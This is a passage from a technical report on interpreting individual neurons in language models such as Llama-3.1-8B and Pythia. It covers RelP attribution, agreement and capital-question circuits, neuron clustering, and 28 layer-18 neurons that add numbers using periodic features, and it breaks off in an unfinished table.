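The doubling occurs because both factors grow with x. Raising x by 1% raises the product by about 2%, but multiplying x by the gradient gives the output only if the output grows in proportion to x. The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient wherever it passes through the product. Without it, each gated layer on a path would double the path's score, so the score of a path through ten such layers would be 1,024 times too large. Arora and colleagues prove that with the half rule, the scores add up to the output they are meant to explain. They call this property completeness, a term they also use for a test of circuits.

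The half rule also changes the scores in the earlier example, where zeroing either neuron 1 or neuron 2 removed a later neuron's whole activation of −2.576. Plain activation times gradient gives each of the two neurons the full −2.576. RelP gives each half, −1.288, so the scores sum to the later neuron's activation, but neither score predicts the effect of zeroing one neuron. An even split is a reasonable convention for a product that depends on both factors, and a RelP score is best read as a share of the output.

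Freezing also hides some effects. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so if a neuron matters because it changes which positions an attention head attends to, RelP assigns it no attribution. RelP also assigns none to the confidence neurons described earlier, which work by changing rms(r).

*RelP* (2025) compares the method with activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation with its value from another text and measure the result. Across eight models, including GPT-2, Qwen2 and Gemma 2, RelP's scores match the measured effects better than activation times gradient does, particularly for the residual stream and for whole feedforward outputs. On a public benchmark for circuits made of attention heads and whole layers, however, Arora and colleagues found an average error of 0.08 for both RelP and the best method that uses ordinary gradients, compared with 0.74 for ranking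 components at random. They call RelP the best-performing method on this benchmark, but its average ties for first. Because the benchmark doesn't test individual neurons, evidence for using RelP on them has to come from other tests.

### Subject and verb

Arora and colleagues ran such a test on Llama-3.1-8B, using a standard set of sentences in which the verb must agree with its subject.

| Kind of sentence | Example | Correct verb | Wrong verb |
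|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | are | is |
| Prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | have | has |
| After a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | does | do |
| Inside a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | like | likes |

Each sentence is paired with one whose subject has the opposite number, which changes the correct verb. Each kind of sentence has 300 pairs for computing the attribution scores and 40 other pairs for testing. The measure m is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one.

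To build a circuit of size k, Arora and colleagues kept the k units with the highest scores and set all other units of the same type to their average activations. They counted the same neuron at two token positions as two units. For the neuron circuits, they ablated only feedforward neurons, so the attention layers kept running and do not count toward k.

Two numbers describe how good a circuit is. Write m(all) for the value of m in the intact model, m(none) for its value when every unit is ablated, m(C) for its value when only the circuit is left, and m(rest) for its value when only the circuit is ablated. Then

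Faithfulness = (m(C) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Completeness = (m(rest) − m(none)) / (m(all) − m(none))

Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with everything ablated. If the circuit alone reaches 4, its faithfulness is 0.75. If the model without the circuit still reaches 2, completeness is 0.25. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0, because nothing outside it contributes to the logit difference. The two tests detect different failures. When two groups of neurons can each produce the logit difference, one group alone may be perfectly faithful, but completeness stays high because the other group still works when the first is ablated.

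With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on both, averaged over the four kinds of sentence. That is a very small share of the over two million neuron positions in a five-token prompt.

The result held without matched pairs, when Arora and colleagues computed scores from the original sentences alone, against a baseline of zero. Circuits made of neurons were again much smaller than circuits made of other parts of the model, and RelP again needed fewer neurons than integrated gradients. This matters because ordinary text usually has no matched counterpart.

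The neurons are partly interpretable. In a 500-unit circuit for sentences like "The secretaries near the cars", the neurons at the subject and the preposition after it are mostly in the middle layers, and several relate to grammatical number. For example, neuron 17.4140 activates positively on plural nouns in several languages. At the last noun, just before the verb, the important neurons are in very late layers and relate to the form of the verb. One of them, 29.10537, activates before forms of "be" in English, Italian and Dutch, and the sign of its activation depends on the form.

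The automatic descriptions by Choi and colleagues are less clear. Positive activations of neuron 17.4140 are described as marking "words indicating qualities or categories", and Arora and colleagues had to look at the example texts to see the plurals. Many other neurons in the circuit have descriptions with no obvious connection to grammatical number, such as Chinese names or the word "Times". These neurons may have a role in agreement that the descriptions don't capture, or they may affect the verb's logits for other reasons.

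### Before or after the output projection

Arora and colleagues also built circuits from the coordinates of the layer output, which earlier comparisons had used as their neuron baseline. When they used integrated gradients for both kinds of circuit, those built from neuron activations were about 100 times smaller.

The sum over neurons explains why the choice matters so much. Coordinate j of the layer output is

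y_j = Σ_i a_i o_(i,j)

where o_(i,j) is entry j of neuron i's output vector. One coordinate therefore mixes a small piece of every neuron in the layer, 14,336 of them in Llama-3.1-8B. And a single neuron's contribution is generally spread over all 4,096 coordinates. Someone who wants to keep only that neuron can do so with one unit before the output projection but needs thousands of units after it, each of which brings along parts of every other neuron.

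This is the difference between the hidden layer's privileged basis and the residual stream's arbitrary axes. Arora and colleagues found a matching difference in the attribution scores. The scores for activations were more spread out and had more extreme values than those for layer outputs, so a few top units covered more of the total effect. The top activation units were also distributed fairly evenly over the model's depth, while the top coordinates of the layer outputs were concentrated in the last two layers.

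When earlier work tested output coordinates and found that "neurons" make poor circuits, that result is therefore not evidence against neurons as this report defines them.

### Neurons compared with learned features

The more ambitious claim is that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as SAE features. With integrated gradients, neurons were slightly less sparse. Switching to RelP closed the gap on Llama-3.1-8B because it helped neurons a lot and SAEs trained on layer outputs only slightly. It did not help SAEs trained on the residual stream.

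The comparison favours the SAEs in one respect. An SAE only approximates a layer's output, and Arora and colleagues let SAE circuits include the leftover error as a unit if its score was high enough. This error is a vector with thousands of entries but counts as one unit, so a circuit could look small because much of its computation is in a few unexplained error terms. Neuron circuits have no such terms, since the neurons' outputs sum exactly to the layer's output.

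The results on other models are less clear. Arora and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-2B, with SAEs of about 16,000 and 65,000 features, and on Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs of about 16,000. In both models, circuits of activations were again far smaller than circuits of layer outputs. Arora and colleagues describe the neurons as "competitive" with the SAEs or approaching their performance, but do not quantify the difference. For this task, the evidence supports the claim that neurons match SAEs on Llama and nearly match them on Gemma. Verb agreement in short template sentences is also an easy case, because grammatical number is common and has only two values.

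In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) compared neurons with transcoders more broadly. A transcoder is a separate network trained to reproduce a feedforward layer's output from its input, using a few active features at a time. To get a similarly small set of active features from neurons, Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the 50 or so neurons with the strongest activations at each token and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate features.

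The outcome depends on the test:

- When the pruned layer replaced the original one, the model's predictions changed more than they did with a transcoder. After Shabalin and Piotrowski trained one linear map to correct the pruned layer's output, the predictions changed less than with a transcoder. The reconstruction of the layer output stayed much worse.
- Neurons did as well as or better than eight transcoders at detecting 113 concepts from a few units.
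- On 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature really responded to the phrase in 75.6% of cases. For neurons the figure was close to zero.
- In graphs of how a prediction arises, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders accounted for more of the prediction than the same number of neurons did. Another kind of transcoder did not.

The trained correction weakens the first result as an argument for neurons, whose appeal is that they need no training. But a single linear map can't add new concepts, so the information that matters for predictions must already be in the strongest activations. The phrase test shows a limit of neurons. A model has to represent far more two-word phrases than it has neurons, so it has to spread each phrase over several. The neurons in a mixture-of-experts version of Gemma 4, which has many more of them, matched phrases in 20.1% of cases.

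The two bases overlap. In late layers, features that closely match one neuron accounted for over half of all transcoder activations in many of the models. These were also the features that reappeared when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different starting point. Early layers had few of them. So in the second half of a model, a graph of learned features may largely be a graph of neurons, while in the first half the choice between neurons and features matters.

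When tested on their strongest activations, neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but they were noticeably harder to interpret when the test included weaker activations. Circuits built from high attribution scores may avoid part of this problem if the scores tend to select strong activations, but a weak activation with a large gradient can also produce a high score.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

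Verb agreement has a small circuit, but the task requires only one fact, whether the subject is singular or plural. Answering a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" should take two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues used learned features to find both steps in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues looked for them among the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 50 questions of this form.

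They used RelP to trace the sum of the five highest next-token logits and kept every neuron whose score was at least 0.5% of that sum. They manually excluded 12 neurons that had appeared at many token positions in every dataset they traced. These neurons are always active, so they seemed unrelated to capitals.

The choice of what to trace may have contributed to this. A neuron that only raises all the logits equally would get a high score, because it increases the sum of the top five, but it would have no effect on the answer. Tracing the difference between the logits for "Austin" and another city, as in the agreement test, would avoid this problem, but the researcher would have to choose the other city.

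For the Dallas question, 257 neurons remained. Arora and colleagues read the descriptions from Choi and colleagues, selected 23 neurons whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful, and sorted them into six clusters.

| Cluster | Neurons | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | "Capital" in English or several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | "State" in English or several languages, statehood |
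| Dallas | 2 | Mostly Houston, and various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Contexts involving capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Words ending in "un", in one case |

The names describe the clusters' apparent roles in this question, but individual neurons can have broader or stranger roles. For example, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds primarily to Houston.

Arora and colleagues tested the clusters by steering them, or multiplying their neurons' activations by a number α. They picked one α between −4 and 4 for each cluster. Setting α to 0 is zero ablation, a value above 1 strengthens the neurons, and a negative value reverses their contributions. Steering changed the model's top answer for every cluster except "state", and the changes fitted the clusters' names. For example, when they suppressed the "Texas" cluster, the model named capitals of other states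 instead.

That last result is good evidence that the model answers in two steps. If it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, suppressing neurons for Texas should not make it name another state's capital. The evidence would be stronger with a control that multiplies the activations of random neurons with equally large contributions by the same α. Reversing a neuron and making it four times as strong can give the residual stream values it never has on ordinary text, which might be enough to change some answers.

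A single neuron, 23.8079, gave the clearest result. It has the highest score in the "say a capital" cluster, and its activations are negative on "is" in statements about state capitals. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions. In most cases this could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This wrong answer suggests that the model has already identified the state and that the neuron helps turn the state into a capital. The multipliers at most double the neuron's normal activation, so the result is easier to trust than one from a multiplier of −4.

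It is less clear that the 23 neurons are the circuit. Arora and colleagues chose them because their descriptions made sense, which favours neurons that fit the expected explanation, already known from the Claude model. The other 234 traced neurons might repeat the same steps, do something else that the answer depends on, or have high scores without affecting the answer. The steering tests don't distinguish these possibilities. Keeping only the 23 neurons and ablating the rest, as in the agreement test, would show how much of the answer they can produce.

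The complete circuits are also impractical to read. In the agreement task, Arora and colleagues traced the links between the top 1,000 neurons and needed about 100,000 links to reach a faithfulness above 80%. They name the number of neurons as a main limitation of their method and ask for principled ways to group them.

### Grouping the neurons automatically

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, replaced the hand selection with a program that groups traced neurons and describes each group. The grouping uses each neuron's role in the traced questions instead of the texts that activate it elsewhere. For every question, the program computes two lists:

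- how much each token of the question contributed to the neuron's activation;
- how much the neuron contributed to each of the top five logits.

Reading texts that strongly activate a neuron is a poor substitute for tracing, because researchers tend to look only at the words around the activation. Arora and colleagues found that the eight preceding tokens explain a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. In the first layer, the neuron with the largest effect on a prediction was at an earlier token more than half the time.

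Two neurons belong together if their input lists are similar and their output lists are too. The program computes the cosine similarity of each pair of lists, sets negative values to zero, and combines the two results with a harmonic mean, which for numbers p and q is 2pq/(p + q). Similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 combine to 0.85. If the output similarity is instead −0.8, because one neuron promotes what the other suppresses, the result is 0, whereas the ordinary average of 0.9 and −0.8 would be 0.05. The program averages the combined values over all the questions in which both neurons appear, then applies a standard clustering method.

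This mostly succeeds in separating neurons with opposite effects. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs of neurons within a cluster had entirely opposite effects on the logits, compared with 10% to 23% of pairs when standard methods were applied to the lists directly. However, the clusters are not well separated, scoring 0.19 on a scale where 0 means overlapping and 1 means clearly distinct. Arora and colleagues also choose the number of clusters by hand, and a different number would divide the same neurons differently.

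Language models then write a description of each cluster's inputs and another of its outputs. On eight clusters that people had put together for the Texas question, the input descriptions were about as good as a human expert's, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78 between predicted and actual scores. The output descriptions were better than the expert's, with 0.81 against 0.65. The language model's figure is for the best of 20 attempts, which gives it an advantage.

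On the Dallas question, the intact model gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Arora and colleagues zeroed each cluster in turn.

| Cluster set to zero | Most notable result |
|---|---|
| "Capital city first token" | "Texas" becomes the top answer, at 93.4% |
| "Dallas Texas" | "Austin" falls to 52.7%, "Oklahoma" rises to 22.1% |
| "Not southern capitals" | "Austin" rises to 98.4% |

The program found the step from state to capital without anyone choosing neurons by their descriptions. It also found neurons that work against the correct answer, which a person looking for helpful steps might leave out. Zeroing is a milder test than the earlier multipliers, so these effects are more convincing.

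Zeroing the 64 clusters one at a time changed the top answers very little in most cases. Those clusters could be unimportant, or other clusters could make up for the loss of each one. "Austin" kept more than half its probability without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, so other parts of the model must also carry information about the state. Zeroing pairs or larger sets of clusters would help tell these explanations apart.

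Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used a simpler method, giving a language model short descriptions of the units in a graph and asking it to group them. On 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, it produced a group for the correct state or country 97 times. Suppressing that group made the right answer less likely, and doubling it made the right answer more likely. This cost about five cents per question, whereas a person can need one or two hours to annotate a graph.

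These figures are for transcoder features in Gemma-2-2B, so they don't show that neurons can be grouped as easily from descriptions alone. The descriptions of neurons in the agreement circuit suggest that grouping neurons may be harder. On arithmetic questions, Patel and colleagues found that even the labels for groups of transcoder features were too coarse to show the known structure. Their method also ignores how the units affect one another and where each unit is in the model and the prompt.

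### How an agreement circuit changes during training

All of these circuits come from finished models. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) followed verb agreement through the training of Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints. They studied one training run of a model with about 1 billion parameters and ten runs of a model with 410 million. The half rule doesn't apply to the Pythia models because their GELU layers are ungated, so each neuron has only one reading vector and there is no product. RelP can still score the neurons by freezing the factor Φ(z) in GELU.

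The sentences were of the form "The key to the cabinet", followed by "is" or "are". Yao and colleagues measured circuits by necessity and sufficiency. Suppose the log-probability of "is" is 3 higher than that of "are" after "The key to the cabinet" and 3 lower after "The keys to the cabinet". If replacing some neurons' activations with their averages reduces the first gap from 3 to 1.5, those neurons have a necessity of 50%. If copying their activations from the plural sentence reduces the same gap from 3 to 0, halfway to −3, they have a sufficiency of 50%. For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues estimated how many of the top neurons at the subject are needed to reach 50% on both measures.

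The models learned agreement within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps. The larger model got 99.0% of the pairs right at that point and 94.8% at the end. Its circuit kept changing even though its behaviour changed little. Two attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a different head did so later. In most runs, the number of neurons needed tended to fall until about halfway through training, then levelled off.

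The circuit did not shrink steadily. In the larger model, it had 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two runs, the circuit grew substantially at some point. These sizes are rough estimates, because Yao and colleagues tested only powers of two and interpolated between them. The circuit's membership was more stable than its size, with 18 of the 21 neurons from step 18,000 still in the circuit at the end of training.

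After further pruning, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal in the finished larger model. They also worked on other kinds of agreement sentences and on examples from Wikipedia. The count of 18 is not comparable with the 200 neurons in Llama, because those had to reproduce nearly all of the behaviour on four kinds of sentence with everything else ablated.

The Pythia results show that an ungated model can also end up with a very small circuit of neurons, so gating is not necessary for one. Arora and colleagues suggest that the switch to gated layers may have let models represent more features while keeping their activations sparse, and this may still be true. The results also mean that a circuit found at one checkpoint may not describe a later checkpoint of the same model, even if both make the same predictions.

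## Twenty-eight neurons that add numbers in Llama-3.1-8B

Addition problems can show how a group of neurons picks one answer out of many, because the correct sum determines what the neurons together should produce. Agreement sentences can't show this, since a verb is either singular or plural. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) attribute most of what layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B does on addition problems to 28 of its neurons. The same neurons matter for sums such as "6+8=" and for questions about months, weekdays and hours.

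### Fourteen or February

Engels and colleagues had shown that language models represent months as points on a circle, so a model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around the circle. It would then be adding modulo 12, without going past 12. Alternatively, it could turn August into 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 into February.

Feucht and colleagues conclude that Llama uses the second method. Its mistakes suggest this too. The model is always right when the month's number and the offset add up to 12 or less, but it is right only 55% of the time when they add up to more. If the model were moving around a circle, the step from December to January should be no harder than any other.

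To test the idea directly, they first had to find where the model holds the sum. They used distributed alignment search, which looks for a few directions in the residual stream that carry one particular quantity. Suppose h_o is the stream at the last token of "two months after April" and h_c is the stream at the last token of "six months after October". The method replaces h_o with

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

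where R is a matrix whose k columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. This copies k coordinates from the second prompt and leaves everything else alone. If those coordinates carry the starting month and nothing else, the model should now answer "December", two months after October. Training adjusts R to make that answer likely, while the model's own weights stay fixed. The largest k that Feucht and colleagues tried was 16, in a stream of 4,096 dimensions.

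Just before the feedforward layer in layer 18, swapping the starting month, day or hour, or the offset, worked 93% to 99% of the time. After the feedforward layer, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, but swapping the answer now worked. This suggests that the feedforward layer combines the two inputs. For ordinary sums, swapping either number worked only 62% to 64% of the time even before the feedforward layer, so the two inputs were harder to separate.

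They then copied the answer coordinates from month questions into ordinary sums. After a copy from "six months after August", the model tended to output 14 (8 + 6), whatever numbers the ordinary sum contained. Over 60% of copies produced the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and none made a month more likely. Copies from questions with sums of 9 and 21 produced different numbers, although both sums correspond to September. Even when the model had answered the month question wrongly, the copy produced the correct sum 63% of the time.

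This is good evidence for an intermediate sum, because Feucht and colleagues trained the directions on each task separately, not on copying between tasks. It also fits their finding that no circle of answer months reliably appears at the last token until layers 22 to 25. How those later layers turn 14 into February remains unexplained.

### Choosing neurons by what they write

A neuron's activation changes from prompt to prompt, but its contribution a_i o_i always lies along the same line, so one number describes how much of it falls within the answer directions:

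ω_i = |Rᵀo_i| / |o_i|

The bars mean length. Like a cosine, ω_i doesn't depend on the length of o_i. Finding R takes thousands of prompts, but anyone who has R can score all 14,336 neurons in the layer from their weights alone. The undivided layer output has no fixed score because its direction varies with the prompt.

With 16 answer directions, a random output vector would have an ω of about 0.06. Feucht and colleagues plotted the scores for ordinary addition and picked a threshold of 0.4 by eye. Twenty-eight neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, exceeded it. The same threshold gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

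At an ω of 0.4, only 16% of the output vector's squared length lies in the answer directions. The score also doesn't depend on how active a neuron is, so a neuron just below the threshold could write more of the answer than one above it. Gradient attribution accounts for activations, and Shilov and colleagues found that 17 of the 28 neurons were among its top 40 in the layer for ordinary sums.

Shabalin and Piotrowski applied the same selection rule to three transcoders for this layer. They found 50, 48 and 87 features with the same periodic patterns as the neurons, and most of these closely matched single neurons.

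### Numbers as positions on several circles

The activations of the 28 neurons rise and fall regularly as the sum increases. One with a period of 10, for example, responds in much the same way to sums of 4, 14 and 24. A Fourier feature of period T represents a number n as a point on a circle,

(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T))

which records only the remainder when n is divided by T. The neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with its own period. These periods suit numbers written in base ten. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had already found a separate circle for each digit in Llama 3 8B.

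For 6 + 8, the position on the period-2 circle is 0 + 0 = 0, because both numbers are even. On the period-5 circle it is 1 + 3 = 4, and on the period-10 circle it is 4, the remainder when 6 + 8 = 14 is divided by 10. To see how such positions can pick out one number, suppose each circle of period T adds cos(2π(m − 14)/T) to the score of every candidate answer m. The real model may not weight the circles equally.

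| Candidate | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 50 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 13 or 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 4 or 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 3.12 |
| 34 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 3.50 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 114 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The period-100 circle alone could distinguish all the numbers from 0 to 99, but it separates 14 from 13 by only 0.002, whereas the period-2 circle separates them by 2. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed just the two period-2 neurons, probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours, as we would expect from this difference. Copied sums sometimes came out 100 too high, perhaps because all six periods in the table divide 100, so the circles can't distinguish 14 from 114.

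The larger periods are the least certain part of this account. For "four hours after 18:00", the neurons with periods up to 20 point to 22, but those with periods of 50 and 100 are almost inactive. The active circles all repeat after 20, so their values are the same for 2, 22 and 42. The model must get the missing information elsewhere, perhaps from neurons below the threshold. Feucht and colleagues think they probably missed some neurons with large periods. The information could also come from a feature that grows with the number. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) reports such a feature alongside the circles in GPT-J, an older model.

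### Why multiplication helps

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles, and the cosine of a sum of angles consists of two products:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

On the period-5 circle, 6 is at 72 degrees and 8 is at 216. The product of their cosines is −0.250 and the product of their sines is −0.559. Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.309, the cosine of 288 degrees. This is the angle for 4, the remainder when 6 + 8 is divided by 5. A gated neuron can compute something similar by reading one number through its gate vector and the other through its input vector.

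On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons divide the inputs in roughly this way. Neuron 18.8887's gate opens when the starting hour is a multiple of five, and its input value responds when the offset is one more than a multiple of five. The other 11 neurons mix both inputs in both vectors, and all 28 do so on ordinary sums. So the formula shows why multiplication is useful, but the neurons don't each compute one of its terms. The summed contributions of the six period-5 neurons point roughly to the right place on the circle.

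The two period-2 neurons are another example of why the sign of an activation matters. Neuron 18.1712 pushes towards even sums and neuron 18.10297 towards odd ones, even though their output vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.997 within the answer directions. Their effects differ because the activation of 18.1712 is always negative, which can't be seen from the output vectors alone.

### Keeping, zeroing and flipping the neurons

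In three separate tests, Feucht and colleagues zeroed the other 14,308 neurons in layer 18, zeroed only the 28, and reversed the signs of the 28 activations. The other layers ran normally in all three. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for offsets of up to one week, one year or one day, and for sums of two numbers from 1 to 100.

| Task | Intact | Only the 28 kept | The 28 zeroed | The 28 flipped | Chance |
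|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

On these prompts, the 28 neurons alone can provide most of layer 18's contribution to the model's answers. Without them, the model is much less accurate but still far better than chance, so other neurons or layers must also contribute.

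Flipping does more harm than zeroing because it turns evidence for the correct sum into evidence against it, whereas zeroing only removes that evidence. In the made-up scoring above, zeroing all the circles gives every candidate a score of 0, so the answer depends on the rest of the model. Flipping gives 14 a score of −6, the lowest possible. On the period-10 circle, a reversed vector points to 9 instead of 4. Flipping also changes each neuron's contribution by twice as much as zeroing does, so some of the extra harm may come from this larger change.

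The table has no control with 28 other neurons whose contributions are equally large. It also omits the accuracy with the whole layer zeroed, which would show how much accuracy the 28 neurons restore.

The months results are harder to interpret because the intact model is poor at the task. With offsets of up to 24 months, its accuracy is 64.9%. Keeping just the 28 neurons raises this to 70.8%, so the rest of the layer seems to lower accuracy slightly on these questions. (The paper labels these figures as covering offsets 13 to 24, but they match whole numbers of questions only if they cover all offsets.) A wrong month can also result from a wrong sum or from a failure to convert the right sum into a month, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the two. Copying the answer coordinates into an ordinary sum after zeroing the neurons would show whether the sum had changed.

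Results were more mixed for other wordings. When asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth, the intact model was right only 18.8% of the time, so the drop to 13.2% with the 28 neurons zeroed is weak evidence about their role. When the question asked for the time of a flight, accuracy fell from 39.5% to 23.0% with the 28 zeroed and to 20.3% with only the 28 kept, so the rest of the layer mattered at least as much as they did.

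Feucht and colleagues also tried to change answers by moving the stream to the circle positions of a different sum. This worked well on average, but only after they made the circles ten times their natural size, and it largely failed for "three months after January". For this reason, Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the research, calls the account "compelling, but incomplete" in its post *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*. The weekday evidence is also weaker because the researchers chose how to number the days after seeing the results. The copying experiments fit best if Monday is 5, while the steering experiments fit best if Saturday is 0 and Monday is therefore 2. The effect of zeroing the neurons doesn't depend on the numbering.

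### One procedure or many rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, had earlier described arithmetic in Llama3-8B as a "bag of heuristics". In their account, each neuron follows a simple rule, such as responding when a number is even or when the result lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the logits of suitable answers. For each of the four basic operations, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour. An automatic test matched 91% of these neurons to at least one rule. Zeroing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covered.

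The two accounts partly overlap. A rule for even sums is a period-2 feature, and a rule for sums ending in 4 looks like a period-10 feature. A neuron with a period of 100 would seem to follow a range rule if one looked only at sums below 100. Feucht and colleagues studied one operation and one layer, with numbers up to 100, and left all the other layers running, so their results don't rule out separate heuristics elsewhere. Nikankin and colleagues accept that Fourier features play a role, but consider them only part of the mechanism.

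Both accounts are compatible with neurons that serve several kinds of question. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that Llama-3 models share a compact set of arithmetic neurons across symbols, word problems and Python code. When a model solved an addition or subtraction problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the failures. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the result doesn't show whether the neurons computed it with circles or with separate rules.

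The main disagreement is whether the neurons form an organised system. In layer 18, the contributions of neurons with the same period add up to the right position on a circle, which an unordered collection of rules would not explain. One could test this further by fitting a wave to each neuron's activations on sums up to 100 and using it to predict the activations on sums from 101 to 200. A neuron with a period of 50 should repeat its pattern on these larger sums, while one that detects results between 20 and 40 should stay inactive.

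## Finding groups of neurons without choosing a task first

The researchers who found the agreement, capital and addition neurons all chose a behaviour first and then wrote prompts for it, so they could only find groups for behaviours that someone had thought of. Shilov and colleagues instead recorded which neurons in Llama-3.1-8B mattered on ten million mostly ordinary prompts, looked for neurons that often mattered together, and only then examined what those neurons did. They call these groups communities.

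### From ten million prompts to communities

Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from Wikipedia and a quarter from mathematical web pages. Shilov and colleagues added about half a million prompts of particular kinds, such as code and quiz questions, where they expected small groups of neurons to matter, so the search still involved some choice of tasks.

They computed every neuron's attribution score at the last token of each prompt, using the log-probability of the model's top next token as the output, and ignored the score's sign. They kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, or 150 of 430,080 neurons. They left out the last two layers because the scores there were spread over more neurons, even on a single prompt, and made the grouping noisier.

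Neurons that appear on many prompts will often appear together by chance. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues computed a z-score for each pair, which is the number of standard deviations by which the pair's joint appearances exceed the number expected by chance. Suppose two neurons each make the top five on 10,000 of the ten million prompts. If they were unrelated, they should coincide on about 10 prompts, with a standard deviation of about 3, so 60 joint appearances give a z-score of about 16. Two unrelated neurons that each appear on a million prompts should coincide on about 100,000, so 100,300 joint appearances give a z-score of only about 1.

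Two neurons were linked in the graph if their z-score was at least 8 and they coincided on at least five prompts. The second condition matters for rare neurons, because if two neurons appear on just 100 prompts each, a single coincidence gives a z-score of about 32.

The Leiden algorithm then divided the graph into groups. In the version that Shilov and colleagues chose, a group's score is the sum of the z-scores of its internal links, minus a fixed amount γ for every pair of members, linked or not. Suppose neurons A and B have a z-score of 200 with each other, and each has a z-score of 40 with neuron C. At γ = 32, the best division puts all three together. At γ = 128, only A and B stay together, and at γ = 256, all three are separate. No single value suits every behaviour, so Shilov and colleagues ran the algorithm at six values from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results, and kept groups of up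 to 128 neurons.

Seventeen neurons each ranked among the top five in their layer on more than 20% of prompts. Shilov and colleagues call these neurons "always on" and removed them from the communities. Arora and colleagues had removed similar neurons from the capitals circuit.

### Three tests on new prompts

Neurons that often appear together don't necessarily control the prediction, since the scores only estimate each neuron's effect. Shilov and colleagues therefore tested the communities on about ten million new prompts. They set activations to zero at the last token and measured how far the next-token probabilities moved, using the KL divergence:

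D(p‖q) = Σ_t p_t ln(p_t/q_t)

Here p_t is the probability of token t in the intact model and q_t is its probability after the change. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the intact model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If a change makes them 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.19. If it swaps them, the divergence is 0.83.

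The divergence is the average drop in the tokens' log-probabilities, weighted by the probabilities that the intact model gives them. A divergence of 0.7 means that the tokens have become about half as likely on a geometric average with those weights, because e^0.7 is about 2.

Each test applies to a set of layers where the community has neurons. The three tests differ in which neurons they set to zero in those layers.

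| Test | Neurons set to zero | KL divergence needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Community necessity | The community | At least 0.7 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | At least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | At most 0.2 |

The layer necessity test checks that the prediction depends on these layers, because otherwise any group of neurons in them would be sufficient. By the paper's definition, a community explains a prompt if it passes all three tests on the same layers. All the attention layers, the other feedforward layers and the earlier token positions keep running as usual. So a sufficient community can preserve the prediction without the other neurons in a few layers, but it doesn't produce the prediction by itself.

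### A vowel after "an"

One community promotes words that begin with a vowel after "an". It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which ended in "an". This shows that the community is specific to "an", but not how often it matters there. To measure that, Shilov and colleagues intervened on six of the community's neurons in 8,000 random prompts ending in the article "an", whether or not the community had passed the tests on them. Each neuron is in a different layer between layer 2 and layer 14. These six layers have 86,016 neurons in total, including four always-on ones.

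| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the top token's probability |
|---|---|---|
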